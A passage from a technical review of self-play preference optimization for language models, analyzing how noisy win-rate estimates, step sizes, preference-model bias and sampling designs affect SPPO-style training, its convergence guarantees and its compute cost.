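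The first row of the ablation matches the results Chen and colleagues give for the checkpoints that Wu and colleagues released. The baseline therefore seems to come from a different training run, perhaps with other settings, and this difference may account for some of the 2.7 points. Without repeated runs, we cannot tell how much the scores vary by chance. PairRM also influences the results in a way that calibration does not change, since in each round Chen and colleagues keep the checkpoint with the highest win rate according to PairRM.

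A smaller step size is a simpler explanation for part of the gain. If S averages 0.6, label calibration gives the same average target as plain SPPO with η = 400. Moving the policy less in each round could improve the results by itself, whether or not PairRM errs mostly on similar pairs.

The paper does not test this, since Chen and colleagues keep η at 1000 and vary only the embedding model and λ. The final win rate ranges from 46.9 to 47.7 across the three embedding models. These models presumably give different average similarities and hence different effective step sizes, but the win rates differ too little to favor either explanation. One useful control would be plain SPPO with η lowered to match the average shrinkage. Another would shuffle the similarities among prompts, which keeps the amount of shrinkage but breaks its link to similar pairs. If S-SPPO beat both, the gain would come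 from choosing the right pairs to discount.

### Votes from people

S-SPPO keeps the biased preference model and tries to correct for its errors. The algorithm of Munos and colleagues can instead use human votes directly, without a preference model. A randomly chosen person's vote is, by definition, an unbiased estimate of h.

Human votes are noisier than the model's soft labels. In the example with a bias of 0.05, four soft labels are as accurate as 46 human votes on different opponents. With 91 votes or more, people give a better estimate than the model could with any number of opponents. SPPO trains on tens of thousands of prompts per model, so collecting 91 votes for each response would take millions of votes. The guarantee also depends on who votes. A small group of paid annotators may differ from the eventual users. If people favor longer responses, their votes will reflect that. This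 preference is part of h by definition, not an error, although a developer may still want to discourage it.

For a single response, combining the preference model with human votes saves almost no votes. One could average the model's probabilities over many opponents, collect human votes on some of them, and add the average difference between vote and probability as a correction. Most of the variation in that difference is vote noise, so reaching a standard error of 0.05 would take 87 votes, compared with 91 using votes alone.

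Each vote removes much more error when it helps correct a mistake that many responses share. About 1,000 votes on pairs of equally good responses of unequal length, spread over many prompts, would estimate how often voters prefer the longer response, with a standard error of 0.016. Comparing that rate with the preference model's average probability for the longer response on the same pairs gives a length correction that applies to every prompt. This works only for mistakes someone has thought to look for, and it needs new votes when the policy starts to write differently. Munos and colleagues limit the second problem by penalizing distance from a reference policy, partly because the preference model may be more accurate on responses like that policy's.

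## What a noisy target does to the regression and to convergence

SPPO trains on p̂(y), a win rate estimated from a few opponents, and its step size η multiplies the estimate's error as well as its margin over 1/2. If a response beats half of its opponents with probability 0.6 and the rest with probability 0.8, its win rate is 0.7, and its regression target at η = 1000 should be 200. With four sampled opponents, the target is typically off by 50 if the comparisons return soft labels and by 229 if they return votes.

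### The best fit and the gradient

Unbiased noise in the estimate p̂ leaves the best fit unchanged because the gradient of the SPPO loss is linear in p̂. Votes can replace soft labels for the same reason. Averaged over the noise, the loss for one response rises only by the constant η²σ², where σ² is the variance of p̂ and already reflects the number of opponents.

The noise makes each gradient less reliable. The error in the target gives the gradient for one response a variance of 4η²σ² · ‖∇ℓ(y)‖², where ℓ(y) is the log-ratio of new to old probability. Averaging over a batch of n prompts divides this variance by n.

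At the start of a round, when ℓ(y) = 0, the useful part of the gradient grows with η just as the noise does. The ratio of signal to noise is then (p − 1/2)/σ for any η, despite the η² factor. Noise makes up a larger share of the gradient later, because the useful part shrinks as ℓ(y) approaches its target and the noise does not. If each update moved ℓ(y) a fraction f of the way toward a freshly estimated target, ℓ(y) would eventually fluctuate around the correct value with a standard deviation of ησ · √(f/(2 − f)). With f = 0.1 and votes from four opponents, that is 53, and a smaller learning rate would reduce it further.

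### Averaging the noise or memorizing it

SPPO estimates each target once per round, so a second pass over the data within a round repeats the same errors. Whether the errors cancel depends on how much of what the model learns from one prompt carries over to others.

In linear regression, if d parameters fit N targets with equal, independent noise, the fitted values keep on average d/N of the targets' noise variance. That is 1% with 400 parameters and 40,000 targets, but with as many parameters as targets, the fit reproduces every error. A language model has billions of parameters, so it could also reproduce every error, although a short training run uses only a little of that capacity.

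Suppose the model does memorize every target. The new policy is then proportional to π_t(y) · exp(η p̂(y)), with the estimate in place of the true win rate. Writing p̂ = p + e, where the error e has mean zero and variance σ², the average of the multiplier is

E[ exp(η p̂) ] = exp(ηp) · ( 1 + η · E[e] + η² · E[e²]/2 + ... ) ≈ exp(ηp) · ( 1 + η²σ²/2 ),

as long as ησ is small. The log-ratios are still right on average, but the probabilities are not, because a lucky estimate raises a probability by more than an equally unlucky one lowers it. Kinds of response with noisier estimates therefore gain probability.

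For example, a response that ties with every opponent has a win rate of 0.5, and so does one that wins with probability 0.02 against half of its opponents and 0.98 against the others. Both should get the same multiplier. With one soft-labeled opponent and η = 1, however, the second response's average multiplier is 1.12 times the first's, which matches the approximation. With η = 10, the approximation no longer holds and the exact factor is 61.

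Votes have a different effect because their variance, p(1 − p), is largest for responses with win rates near 0.5. If the policy memorizes a single vote per response, the average multiplier is 1 + p(e^η − 1), which grows linearly in p instead of exponentially. With η = 10, a response with a win rate of 0.9 should gain on one with a win rate of 0.5 by a factor of e^4, or about 55, but the average multipliers differ by a factor of only 1.8.

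SPPO probably stays well away from this extreme. Wu and colleagues schedule 18 passes over 20,000 prompts in each round but continue from the model after the first pass. If a batch of 64 holds 64 prompts, the first pass takes about 310 updates, during which the learning rate is still warming up toward its peak of 5 × 10⁻⁷.

### What a step size of 1000 asks for

A margin of 0.4 at η = 1000 gives a target of 400, which requires multiplying the probability of the response by e^400, about 10^174. This is impossible for many responses. A response of 500 tokens, each with probability one half, has a log-probability of −347, so even a policy that always gave this response would have a log-ratio of only 347.

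A log-ratio of 400 is close to the average measured between two different chat models. Ye, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model*, sampled responses to 15,000 prompts from Google's chat model Gemma-7B-it and compared their probabilities under that model and the smaller Gemma-2B-it. The average log-ratio was 456. They also cite an earlier training run in which the probability of a response rose by an average factor of more than e^25. If one round of SPPO moves log-ratios by about 25, it covers about 6% of the distance to a target of 400.

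SPPO's constant for log Z adds to the mismatch. Because the exponential function is convex, log Z is at least η times the average win rate, or η/2, and SPPO uses this minimum. Wu and colleagues also work out the case in which responses have a strict order and the better one always wins. In that case, log Z is log((e^η − 1)/η), or about 993 at η = 1000. For a response with a win rate of 0.9, the exact update would give a log-ratio of 900 − 993 = −93, while SPPO's target is +400. Under the exact update, only responses with win rates above 0.993 would become more likely.

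This contradiction has little effect at the start of a round. When ℓ(y) = 0, the gradient of the loss is −2η(p̂(y) − 1/2) · ∇log π(y). This is −2η times a policy gradient with the win rate as the reward and 1/2 as the baseline, a constant subtracted from every reward. Response probabilities sum to 1, so ∇log π(y) averages to zero over the policy's own responses, and any other baseline would give the same expected gradient. After a log-ratio has moved 25 toward a target of 400, the factor multiplying ∇log π(y) has changed by only 6%.

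The baseline does matter if training uses only the best and worst of five responses, as in SPPO's experiments, because these are no longer ordinary draws from the policy. With a baseline of 993 instead of 500, both responses would have negative targets, and training would lower the probability of the best as well as the worst. Wu and colleagues suggest that the constant could be tuned.

While log-ratios are far from their targets, η has less influence than its name suggests. It multiplies the whole gradient, but Adam, the usual optimizer for language models, divides each step by the typical size of recent gradients, which cancels a common factor. The learning rate and the number of updates then determine how far the policy moves. For the same reason, the factor (K−1)/K from the self-comparison would matter little, and a smaller step size is a weaker explanation for the gains of S-SPPO if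 that method stops equally early. However, S-SPPO's shrinkage varies from prompt to prompt, so it still changes which prompts dominate an update.

This argument follows from the formulas and the training settings. Wu and colleagues measured benchmark scores and win rates, which do not show how far the log-ratios moved. Measuring log-ratios after one round would test the argument directly.

### The gradient as an average over pairs

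Near the start of a round, then, what matters is the noise in a policy gradient. With K responses per prompt, leave-one-out estimates and s_i = ∇log π(y_i), the gradient for one prompt is

ĝ = (1/K) · Σ (p̂_i − 1/2) · s_i.

Each p̂_i is an average over the other responses, and the result of a comparison for y_j is one minus the result for y_i. If z_ij is the label of the comparison between y_i and y_j, the sum therefore rearranges into an average over pairs:

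ĝ = 2/(K(K−1)) · Σ φ_ij, with the sum over all pairs i < j and φ_ij = (1/2) · (z_ij − 1/2) · (s_i − s_j).

Statisticians call an average of this kind a U-statistic. For K = 2 there is a single pair, and *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues, 2025) analyzes the resulting gradient, up to a constant factor and a penalty term. It also shows that a sampled version of the IPO loss has the same gradient.

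The standard variance formula for a U-statistic, applied to one component of the gradient, is

Var(ĝ) = 2/(K(K−1)) · [ 2(K−2) · ζ1 + ζ2 ].

Here ζ2 is the variance of φ for one random pair, including the randomness of its label. Each response y has an average φ over all possible opponents and labels, and ζ1 is the variance of that average over y. It equals the covariance between the φ values of two pairs that share one response.

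Vote noise does not change ζ1. Two pairs that share a response have separate votes, so their noise is independent and adds nothing to the covariance. The noise increases only ζ2, by ω = (1/4) · E[ h(1 − h) · (s − s')² ], where s and s' belong to the two responses of a pair. This adds 2ω/(K(K−1)) to the gradient's variance, a term that falls as 1/K², while the term from ζ1 falls only as 1/K. The variance from vote noise in a single response's win rate falls only as 1/(K−1), but the gradient combines K such estimates from K(K−1)/2 votes.

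In the example where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 2/3, suppose the policy gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Let the parameter be the weight of C in a softmax, the function that turns a list of weights into probabilities. Only pairs of C with another response contribute. With soft labels, φ is 1/12 for C against A and −1/12 for C against B. The true gradient is 0.0067 and ζ1 is 0.00023. The value of ζ2 is 0.0022 with soft labels and 0.0200 with votes.

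| K | Pairs per prompt | Standard deviation, soft labels | Standard deviation, votes | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.047 | 0.141 | 3.0 |
| 5 | 10 | 0.019 | 0.046 | 2.4 |
| 10 | 45 | 0.011 | 0.023 | 2.0 |
| 20 | 190 | 0.0075 | 0.0122 | 1.6 |
| 50 | 1,225 | 0.0045 | 0.0059 | 1.3 |

From K = 5 to K = 20, the variance due to votes falls by a factor of 19 and the remaining variance by a factor of 6.4. Even with 20 responses and soft labels, the standard deviation for one prompt exceeds the gradient. Training therefore relies on averaging over the batch. Averaging over 64 prompts with these same preferences would reduce the standard deviation at K = 5 to 0.0024 with soft labels and 0.0058 with votes.

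Like the earlier variance formulas, this one holds only if each comparison uses a different annotator. It also doesn't cover SPPO's selection of the best and worst responses, which discards most of the pairs based on the comparison results.

### Errors over many rounds

Errors from one round carry over because the next round starts from the policy they produced. A regret bound shows how these errors add up. It limits how much better a single fixed response would have done over all T rounds than the policies used in training.

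Let p̂_t(y) be the estimate in round t, and assume that all estimates lie between 0 and 1 and that each round carries out the multiplicative-weights update exactly on them. After T rounds the probability of y is π_1(y) · exp(η Σ p̂_t(y)) divided by the product of the normalizers Z_t. A probability is at most 1, so

η Σ p̂_t(y) ≤ log(1/π_1(y)) + Σ log Z_t.

Hoeffding's lemma gives log Z_t ≤ η p̂_t(π_t) + η²/8, where p̂_t(π_t) is the average estimate over the policy's own responses. Now write p̂_t = p_t + e_t, use the fact that the true win rates average 1/2 under the policy, and divide by ηT. With π̄ for the average of the T policies, the result is

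P(y ≻ π̄) − 1/2 ≤ log(1/π_1(y))/(ηT) + η/8 + (1/T) · Σ [ e_t(π_t) − e_t(y) ].

The left side is the margin by which y beats the average policy, and at an equilibrium it is at most zero for every y. The last term on the right contains all the estimation errors.

Exponentiating a noisy estimate inflates its multiplier on average, but the η/8 term already accounts for this. An estimate between 0 and 1 has a variance σ² of at most 1/4, so the inflation factor 1 + η²σ²/2 is at most 1 + η²/8 per round. This is harmless if η shrinks as the number of rounds grows.

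If the estimates are unbiased, the last term has mean zero. The policy π_t depends on the errors of earlier rounds but not on those of round t, so the errors can't be systematically higher for responses that π_t makes more likely. For a given response, the Azuma-Hoeffding inequality bounds the average error by √(2 ln(1/δ)/T), with probability at least 1 − δ. To make the bound hold for every response at once, one can assign response y a share π_1(y) of the failure probability, which replaces ln(1/δ) with ln(1/δ) + ln(1/π_1(y)).

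For the 500-token response with a log-probability of −347, reducing the sum of the bound's first two terms to 0.05 takes about 69,000 rounds with η = 0.2. The noise then adds at most 0.10 with 95% confidence, even if every estimate is a single vote. SPPO uses three rounds with η = 1000, so the η/8 term alone is 125. The theorem of Wu and colleagues requires η to shrink in proportion to 1/√T and assumes exact win rates, so it gives no useful bound for their own training runs. The gains they measured may be real, but the theorem does not explain them.

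A systematic error does not average out. Suppose that the estimates have an average error b_t(y) of at most ε in either direction. The worst case is an overestimate of ε for the policy's own responses and an underestimate of ε for y. The bound then gains a term

(1/T) · Σ [ b_t(π_t) − b_t(y) ] ≤ 2ε,

which stays the same however many rounds follow. If the preference model satisfies h(y, y') + h(y', y) = 1, its biases average to zero under the policy, so b_t(π_t) is zero and the constant falls from 2 to 1.

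Both constants are attainable. Suppose A beats B with probability 1/2 + ε but the model's estimate is 1/2. A policy that almost always gives B then never changes, even though A beats it with probability nearly 1/2 + ε. For the constant 2, suppose the model breaks the identity by giving B a probability of 1/2 + ε of beating another copy of B. If A truly beats B with probability 1/2 + 2ε and the model's estimate is 1/2 + ε, then A and B have the same estimated win rate against B. The policy again never changes, and A beats it with probability nearly 1/2 + 2ε.

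A preference model with an error of 0.05 can therefore leave a policy that loses 55% of its comparisons with some response, or 60% if the model also breaks the identity. Errors caused by response length or presentation order count toward ε, and so does the selection bias from estimating the win rates of the best and worst responses within their own group. Wu and colleagues measure the distance from equilibrium by the duality gap, which is twice the margin used here, so their constants are twice as large.

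### Convergence with one vote per pair

The regret bound assumes an exact update on estimates for every response. Tiapkin and colleagues drop that assumption and analyze a policy with adjustable parameters, trained by gradient steps on sampled votes. They use the regularized game, which subtracts from each player's payoff β times the KL divergence (the average log-ratio) between its policy and a fixed reference policy.

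Each step draws a batch of prompts, two responses per prompt from the current policy, and one vote per pair. The gradient is the K = 2 case above plus a penalty term. Because log-ratios in the penalty can become very large, the method clips each pair's coefficient to a maximum size M, which introduces a small bias.

With exact gradients, the policy's distance from equilibrium shrinks by a constant factor per step, down to a floor set by how well the parameters can represent the best responses. When the gradients are estimated from votes, the proof uses a learning rate that falls like 1/t at step t and a batch size that grows in proportion to t.

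The growing batch is unusual, and the reason for it is that every update changes both the policy and its best response. The proof measures progress by exploitability, which is how much the best response to the current policy gains against it. In the proof's bound, one step with learning rate γ lowers exploitability by (γc/2) times its current value, where c measures how steep the objective is. Gradient noise raises it by at most about (3/4) · γV/B, where V is the variance from one pair and B is the batch size. The two balance at an exploitability of about 3V/(2cB). Since γ cancels, a larger batch lowers this floor but a lower learning rate does not.

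Tiapkin and colleagues argue that this need for larger batches is more than an artifact of the proof. An upper bound can't establish that, and there is some reason to doubt it. When the policy is a softmax over a table of responses and is close to the equilibrium, the average self-play gradient has a component that pulls the policy back with a strength proportional to β, while the preferences only push it sideways. The noise then adds to the squared distance from equilibrium in proportion to γ², so a fixed batch is enough if the learning rate shrinks. This argument holds only near the equilibrium and doesn't guarantee convergence when training starts far away.

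The schedule determines how many votes the guarantee requires. With one prompt and a table of responses, reaching an exploitability of ε takes a number of steps proportional to 1/ε. Since the batch grows with each step, the total number of votes is proportional to the square of the number of steps, or 1/ε². With many prompts and a more general policy, M has to grow like 1/√ε, which raises the number of steps to the order of 1/ε² and the number of votes to the order of 1/ε⁴, up to logarithmic factors. Halving ε then takes about 16 times as many votes, compared with 4 times as many in the single-prompt case.

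Systematic errors leave a floor here too, but it is proportional to the square of the bias in the gradient, while the floor in the regret bound was proportional to the error itself. The difference comes from the penalty, which makes the equilibrium move smoothly when the payoffs change slightly, so a small error causes only a second-order loss in the regularized game. The formula divides the squared bias by c, which in the known examples does not increase as the penalty gets weaker. The proof also assumes that votes follow the true h, so an error in the preference model would add to the bias from clipping.

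The guarantee requires a strong enough penalty, and Tiapkin and colleagues leave open whether this condition is necessary for the method or only for the proof. They remove it with the proximal-point method, which adds a second penalty for distance from a recent version of the policy, solves the resulting easier game approximately, and repeats with the updated policy. This takes only a few repetitions, and the total number of votes stays of the same order.

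Nash Prox, their practical version, uses a running average of the model's parameters as the recent policy. The extra penalty, whose strength is β', also shrinks the regression target from (z − 1/2)/β to (z − 1/2)/(β + β'). In their experiments on synthetic games, β' is 10β, so the targets are 11 times smaller and their noise variance is 121 times smaller. The signal shrinks too, and the repetitions have to compensate for that.

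They also trained a small language model, Gemma-3-4B, against a 2-billion-parameter preference model and used a 27-billion-parameter model to judge the results. Nash Prox won 56.3% of comparisons with online IPO and 53.4% with online DPO, with 99.9% confidence intervals of ±1.7 points. These results favor the extra penalty, but the experiment did not include a test of the growing batch.

### Convergence with a learned preference model

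In Ye and colleagues' algorithm, the noise is instead in the votes it collects to learn a preference model, since it starts without one. In each round, the algorithm fits a model to all earlier votes and computes the equilibrium of the regularized game under that model. It then chooses a second policy to produce responses on which the model is most uncertain given those votes. It pairs responses from the two policies and collects one vote per pair.

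The theorem assumes that the true h belongs to a finite set H of candidate preference models and that an "oracle" computes the equilibrium for any candidate exactly. With T rounds and

18 · T · log(2T|H|/δ) / ε²

votes in each, at least one round's policy is within ε of the equilibrium, with probability at least 1 − δ. The number of rounds depends on how often new responses can still surprise a model that fits the old votes. The proof shows that the average squared uncertainty over the rounds is at most one half, so some round must be at or below that level. It does not identify the round, and the algorithm picks the final policy with a validation set.

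Since the oracle is exact, there is no need to estimate each response's win rate from a few opponents. Votes on different pairs all help to fit one function, and sampling noise affects the result only through error in that function. With a million candidate functions, T = 10, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives about 357,000 votes per round. For a network like PairRM, with 0.4 billion parameters of 16 bits each, log|H| is about 4.4 billion and the count rises to 80 trillion. The theorem describes how the number of votes scales with ε, but its absolute counts are far too pessimistic for planning.

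Assuming that the true h is in H also rules out a lasting systematic error. If every function in H overestimated how often people prefer longer responses, no number of votes would correct the fit, and an error like the ε in the regret bound would remain.

| Analysis | Noise allowed | Amount needed for accuracy ε | Policy with the guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplicative weights with exact win rates | None | Rounds proportional to 1/ε² | Average of all rounds |
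| Self-play gradient, one prompt | One vote per pair | Votes proportional to 1/ε² | Last |
| Self-play gradient, many prompts | One vote per pair | Votes proportional to 1/ε⁴ | Last |
| Learned preference model with exact equilibria | One vote per pair | Votes per round proportional to 1/ε² | One unidentified round |

The rows are not directly comparable because the first concerns the original game and the others the regularized one, and their constants depend on different properties of the problem. The two analyses with votes cover different kinds of error. A real system that learns its preference model from votes and then trains on sampled responses has both, and neither theorem covers the combination.

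Ye and colleagues built such a system. They replaced the oracle with self-play IPO and the exploring policy with the best of four samples, then ran three rounds starting from a 7-billion-parameter model. The final model's win rate against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2.0 was 17.7%, compared with 9.4% for IPO on a fixed dataset. This result supports collecting new votes as the policy changes, but the experiment does not test how the error depends on the number of votes.

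## What published algorithms sample and what it costs

Convergence proofs require batches that keep growing or tens of thousands of rounds. But published methods draw two to five responses per prompt, and several stop after three rounds.

### What each method draws

Wu and colleagues describe three methods that appeared in 2024 alongside SPPO. Swamy and colleagues tested SPO, which is also short for Self-Play Preference Optimization, on robotics and games. Direct Nash Optimization (DNO) and REBEL train on the difference between two responses' win rates. Iterative Nash Policy Optimization (INPO) also trains on pairs of a better and a worse response. *RSPO* (Tang, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) extends the SPPO loss with a penalty for distance from a reference policy.

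| Method | Responses per prompt | Opponents behind one target | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash-MD, as derived | none sampled | every possible response | exact h |
| Nash-MD-PG | 2 | 1, from a blend of current and reference policy | soft, or one human vote |
| Nash-EMA-PG | 2 | 1, from a running average of past parameters | soft, or one human vote |
| SPPO | 5, or 2 in one experiment | the whole group, itself included | soft |
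| S-SPPO | 5 | the whole group, itself included | soft, pulled toward one half |
| RSPO | 5 | the sampled group | soft |
| Online IPO | – | 1 | winner and loser |
| INPO | – | 1 | winner and loser |
| DNO, as run | – | none | winner and loser, from GPT-4 scores |
| REBEL | – | – | – |
| SPO | – | – | – |

The last five rows are based on how Wu et al. and Tang et al. summarize related work. A dash marks a detail missing from those summaries.

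### Where practice departs from the derivation

Nash-MD (Munos et al.) computes exact win rates against a geometric mixture of the current policy π and the reference policy μ, in which each response has probability proportional to π^(1−β) · μ^β. Normalizing this mixture over all responses is infeasible, so the practical version, Nash-MD-PG, mixes the two models' next-token probabilities and samples one token at a time.

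The true mixture and the token-by-token version are different distributions. Suppose both models open a response with the word "a" or "b" with probability one half each. After "a" they agree on how to continue. After "b" the current policy continues with "c" 90% of the time and "d" 10% of the time, and the reference policy does the opposite. With β = 1/2, the true mixture starts with "b" 37.5% of the time, because it gives less weight to responses on which the models disagree. The token-by-token version starts with "b" half the time. Munos and colleagues leave the effect of this difference to future work. Their method runs both models for every token of an opponent response, so sampling one takes about twice as much computation as sampling an ordinary response.

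Nash-MD-PG also takes one gradient step instead of solving the inner optimization problem in the derivation, and it tunes β separately from the strength of the penalty. The choice of β matters even though there is only one opponent. On a summarization task judged by the language model PaLM 2 Large, the policy trained with β = 0.125 beat the one trained by pure self-play (β = 0) in 59.2% of comparisons and the one trained only against the reference (β = 1) in 83.7%. Munos and colleagues used the same untuned settings for all three policies, so the gaps may partly reflect those settings.

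DNO departs further from its theory. Wu and colleagues report that its derivation fits the gap between two win rates, while its experiments use ordinary DPO. GPT-4 scores each response numerically, and the scores determine the winner and the loser, so the training uses no win rates. The training data also include GPT-4's responses as "gold" examples. SPO derives the multiplicative-weights update but approximates it with general-purpose reinforcement learning algorithms such as PPO.

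S-SPPO has a less visible inconsistency. Chen and colleagues choose the best and worst of five responses by their average log-odds against the group, but compute the training targets from average probabilities. Suppose one response has log-odds of +6 against one rival and −1 against each of the other three, and all the other pairs tie. This response has the highest average log-odds in the group, 0.6, but its estimated win rate is only 0.461, so its target at η = 1000 is −39 before the similarity correction. Training would then lower the probability of the response chosen as best. Such lopsided groups are probably uncommon, and choosing by estimated win rate would avoid the problem without extra computation.

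RSPO keeps SPPO's sampling and its constant baseline of 1/2. Tang and colleagues explain that subtracting the average win rate would reduce noise the most, but small batches estimate this average poorly, so they use 1/2, which they describe as the average once training has converged. Win rates average 1/2 under the policy at every stage, not only at convergence, so the constant reduces noise as much as the true average would.

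### Why one opponent is a valid design

Training needs the direction in which to change the policy, and it can find that direction without an accurate win rate for any single response. Hold the opponent's policy π' fixed. The payoff is the sum of π(y) · π'(y') · h(y, y') over all pairs. Its gradient follows from the identity ∇π(y) = π(y) · ∇log π(y):

∇P(π ≻ π') = the average of h(y, y') · ∇log π(y), with y from π and y' from π'.

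One response and one opponent give an unbiased sample of the gradient. Munos and colleagues use this estimate, subtracting 1/2 from h and adding a penalty term. Sampling a second opponent for the same response would reduce the noise, but so would sampling a new prompt.

Self-play requires holding π' fixed when taking the gradient. P(π ≻ π) equals 1/2 for every π, so a gradient through both players would be zero.

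Subtracting 1/2 makes using a single sampled opponent much more practical. If h is 0.6 against half the opponents and 0.8 against the rest, the average of h² is 0.50, while the average of (h − 1/2)² is 0.05. The factor multiplying ∇log π(y) is then about a third as large on average, and the expected gradient is unchanged. With votes, the subtraction helps less, reducing the average square from 0.70 to 0.25.

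### Generations and comparisons

Take the generation of one response as the unit of cost, and let c be the cost of one comparison. A group of K responses with every pair compared then costs

K + c · K(K−1)/2.

Judging each pair in both orders doubles the second term. The self-comparison is always 1/2 and needs no call to the preference model.

| | K = 2 | K = 5 | K = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 1 | 10 | 120 |
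| Cost, c = 0.02 | 2.02 | 5.2 | 18.4 |
| Cost, c = 0.02, both orders | 2.04 | 5.4 | 20.8 |
| Cost, c = 1 | 3 | 15 | 136 |
| Cost, c = 1, both orders | 4 | 25 | 256 |

A value of c near 0.02 is plausible for a small preference model like PairRM. It has one twentieth of the parameters of an 8-billion-parameter policy and processes two responses, so one comparison needs about a tenth of the arithmetic of one generation, ignoring the prompt. It also processes all the tokens at once, which uses the hardware more efficiently than the policy's token-by-token generation. If generation is therefore five times slower per operation, c is 0.02. A judge as large as the policy that generates written reasoning before each verdict brings c close to 1.

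Comparisons take more compute than generations once the group size K exceeds 1 + 2/c, where c is the compute for one comparison relative to one generation. With c = 0.02, the threshold is 101 responses, so generation by the language model takes most of the compute for any realistic K. With c = 1, the threshold is three responses.

Chen and colleagues timed one round of S-SPPO on Llama-3-8B, using eight H100 GPUs. Generation and annotation took about 49 minutes, building the training targets took a minute and a half, and optimization took 16 minutes, for a total of about 66 minutes. Plain SPPO took the same time to within a few seconds. A round uses about 20,000 prompts, with 100,000 responses and 200,000 pairs. The total excludes choosing the best checkpoint of each round, which also requires new responses and PairRM scores.

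Chen and colleagues timed generation and annotation together, so c cannot be calculated from their figures. PairRM would account for about 2 of the 49 minutes if c = 0.02 and about 8 if c = 0.1. Under the model with c = 0.02, a round would take roughly 37 minutes for a group size of K = 2 and 191 minutes for K = 16, if training still keeps only two responses per prompt. Training on all five responses at K = 5 would raise optimization from 16 to 40 minutes and the round to about 90.

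### Scoring each response once

To compare K responses, a model that scores each response needs K calls, while a pairwise model needs K(K−1)/2. The Bradley-Terry formula then converts the difference between two scores into a pairwise probability. With K = 16 and model calls that each use as much compute as generating one response (c = 1), scoring reduces total compute from 136 to 32 response generations. With c = 0.02, the total falls only from 18.4 to 16.3, which hardly justifies changing methods.

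The usual objection is that scores can't represent a cycle. This matters less than it seems, because scores can still give the right win rates. Suppose every response gets its own Bradley-Terry score, fitted to unlimited comparisons between responses from π_t. Let q(y, y') be the probability that the scores imply. Setting the derivative of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the score of y to zero gives

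Σ π_t(y') · q(y, y') = Σ π_t(y') · h(y, y') = p(y).

The fitted pairwise probabilities may be wrong, but their average over the policy is exactly the win rate. In the running example, where the policy gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the fitted scores are about 0.07, −0.20 and 0.13. With these scores, C beats A with probability 0.52 and B with probability 0.58, while the true values are 0.67 and 0.33. C's win rate is still 0.533.

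The agreement no longer holds when the policy changes. If the probabilities of A, B and C shift to 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, C's true win rate is 0.45, while the old scores give 0.545. Training on the old scores would then raise C's probability when it should lower it. Munos and colleagues therefore expect a reward model to need relearning in each round of data collection. A developer who reuses an existing scoring model needs fewer comparisons but loses the guarantee of agreement, because that model learned from other models' responses.

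The saving is greatest with judges that write critiques. *IRPM* (Song, Xie and colleagues, 2026) trains such a judge to score one response at a time, using only human preferences between pairs of responses. For each pair, training samples several scored critiques of each response and rewards each critique according to how its score compares with the other response's scores. Averaged over three benchmarks, the judge did 2.8% better than the best earlier judges that score one response at a time, and it came close to the leading pairwise judges. However, *IRPM* drops training pairs in which annotators called one response only slightly better. The score differences may therefore rank responses well but give poor probabilities for close pairs, which make up many of the comparisons in a group from a single policy.

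Scores can also drift to the ends of their scale. Bai and colleagues, who score images, found that rewarding a judge with a Bradley-Terry formula pushed the scores of preferred images ever higher and those of the others ever lower, because the formula keeps rewarding a wider gap even after the order is right. Probabilities computed from such scores lie close to 0 or 1, so they behave much like thresholded labels. Bai and colleagues stopped the drift by no longer increasing the reward once the gap exceeds a set margin, but the size of the gap then no longer corresponds to a probability. A trainer who wants win rates from such a judge would have to recalibrate it on pairs with known vote shares.

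A judge whose score varies from one critique to the next can represent cyclic preferences. Suppose A scores 2, 4 or 9, B scores 1, 6 or 8, and C scores 3, 5 or 7, each with equal probability. A then outscores B, B outscores C and C outscores A, each in five of nine cases, although every average score is 5. Comparing the sampled scores directly preserves this cycle, which averaging them first would erase, and needs no further calls to the judge.

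### Comparing each response with a few others

An algorithm that uses a pairwise judge can also skip most pairs. Song and colleagues mention one method that runs a knockout tournament, whose comparisons grow roughly as K log K for K responses, and another that compares every response with a single sampled reference, which takes K − 1 comparisons. They note that the loss from using a single reference has not been quantified.

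The tournament biases win-rate estimates because a response that reaches the second round faces an opponent that has already won once. If responses have a strict order of quality, a first-round winner beats two thirds of the policy's responses on average, whereas an ordinary draw beats half. The shared reference avoids this bias because it is drawn at random, but every response in the group faces it, so a weak reference raises all of their estimates.

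A balanced design avoids both problems. It arranges the K responses in a circle in random order and compares each with its d nearest neighbors, for a total of Kd/2 comparisons. If the pairs are fixed before any results come in, each estimate is unbiased with m = d. Choosing pairs based on earlier results, for example to settle close contests, would bring back selection bias.

The variance formula for the gradient of one prompt, with its constants ζ1 for a response shared between pairs and ζ2 for a single pair, extends to this design:

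Var(ĝ) = (2/(Kd)) · [ ζ2 + 2(d−1) · ζ1 ].

When d = K − 1, this formula is the one for comparing every pair. The table applies it to the running example with K = 16.

| Opponents per response | Comparisons | Standard deviation, soft labels | Standard deviation, votes | Cost, c = 0.02 | Cost, c = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 0.0165 | 0.0499 | 16.2 | 24 |
| 2 | 16 | 0.0129 | 0.0357 | 16.3 | 32 |
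| 4 | 32 | 0.0106 | 0.0258 | 16.6 | 48 |
| 15 | 120 | 0.0085 | 0.0149 | 18.4 | 136 |

With soft labels and an expensive judge, going from 15 opponents to 4 cuts the cost by 65% and raises the standard deviation by 24%. With votes, the same reduction raises the standard deviation by 74%, because fewer comparisons also average out less of the vote noise. With a cheap judge, the saving is at most 12%, so comparing every pair is the sensible default.

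### Reusing opponents

Comparing every response in a group with every other reuses each response as an opponent. Giving each of five responses four opponents of its own takes 25 generations. Sharing four fresh opponents among all five takes 9, and using the five as each other's opponents takes 5. Adding the comparisons, at c = 0.02 generations each, brings the totals to 25.4, 9.4 and 5.2. The shared pool is worth the extra 4.2 units when training keeps only the best and worst responses, because it avoids selection bias.

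Opponents can also carry over from earlier rounds, since storing text costs almost nothing. The estimate then refers to an earlier policy.

Training against past policies is not always a mistake. In fictitious play, a classical algorithm for games, each player responds to the uniform mixture of the opponent's past strategies, and the average strategy converges to the equilibrium. Munos and colleagues rule it out for language models because it requires storing several past policies and sampling from them. Storing the responses instead would avoid this, if the prompts repeat. SPPO, S-SPPO and RSPO split their 60,000 prompts into three parts and use a new part in each round to prevent overfitting, so they never have old responses to the current prompts.

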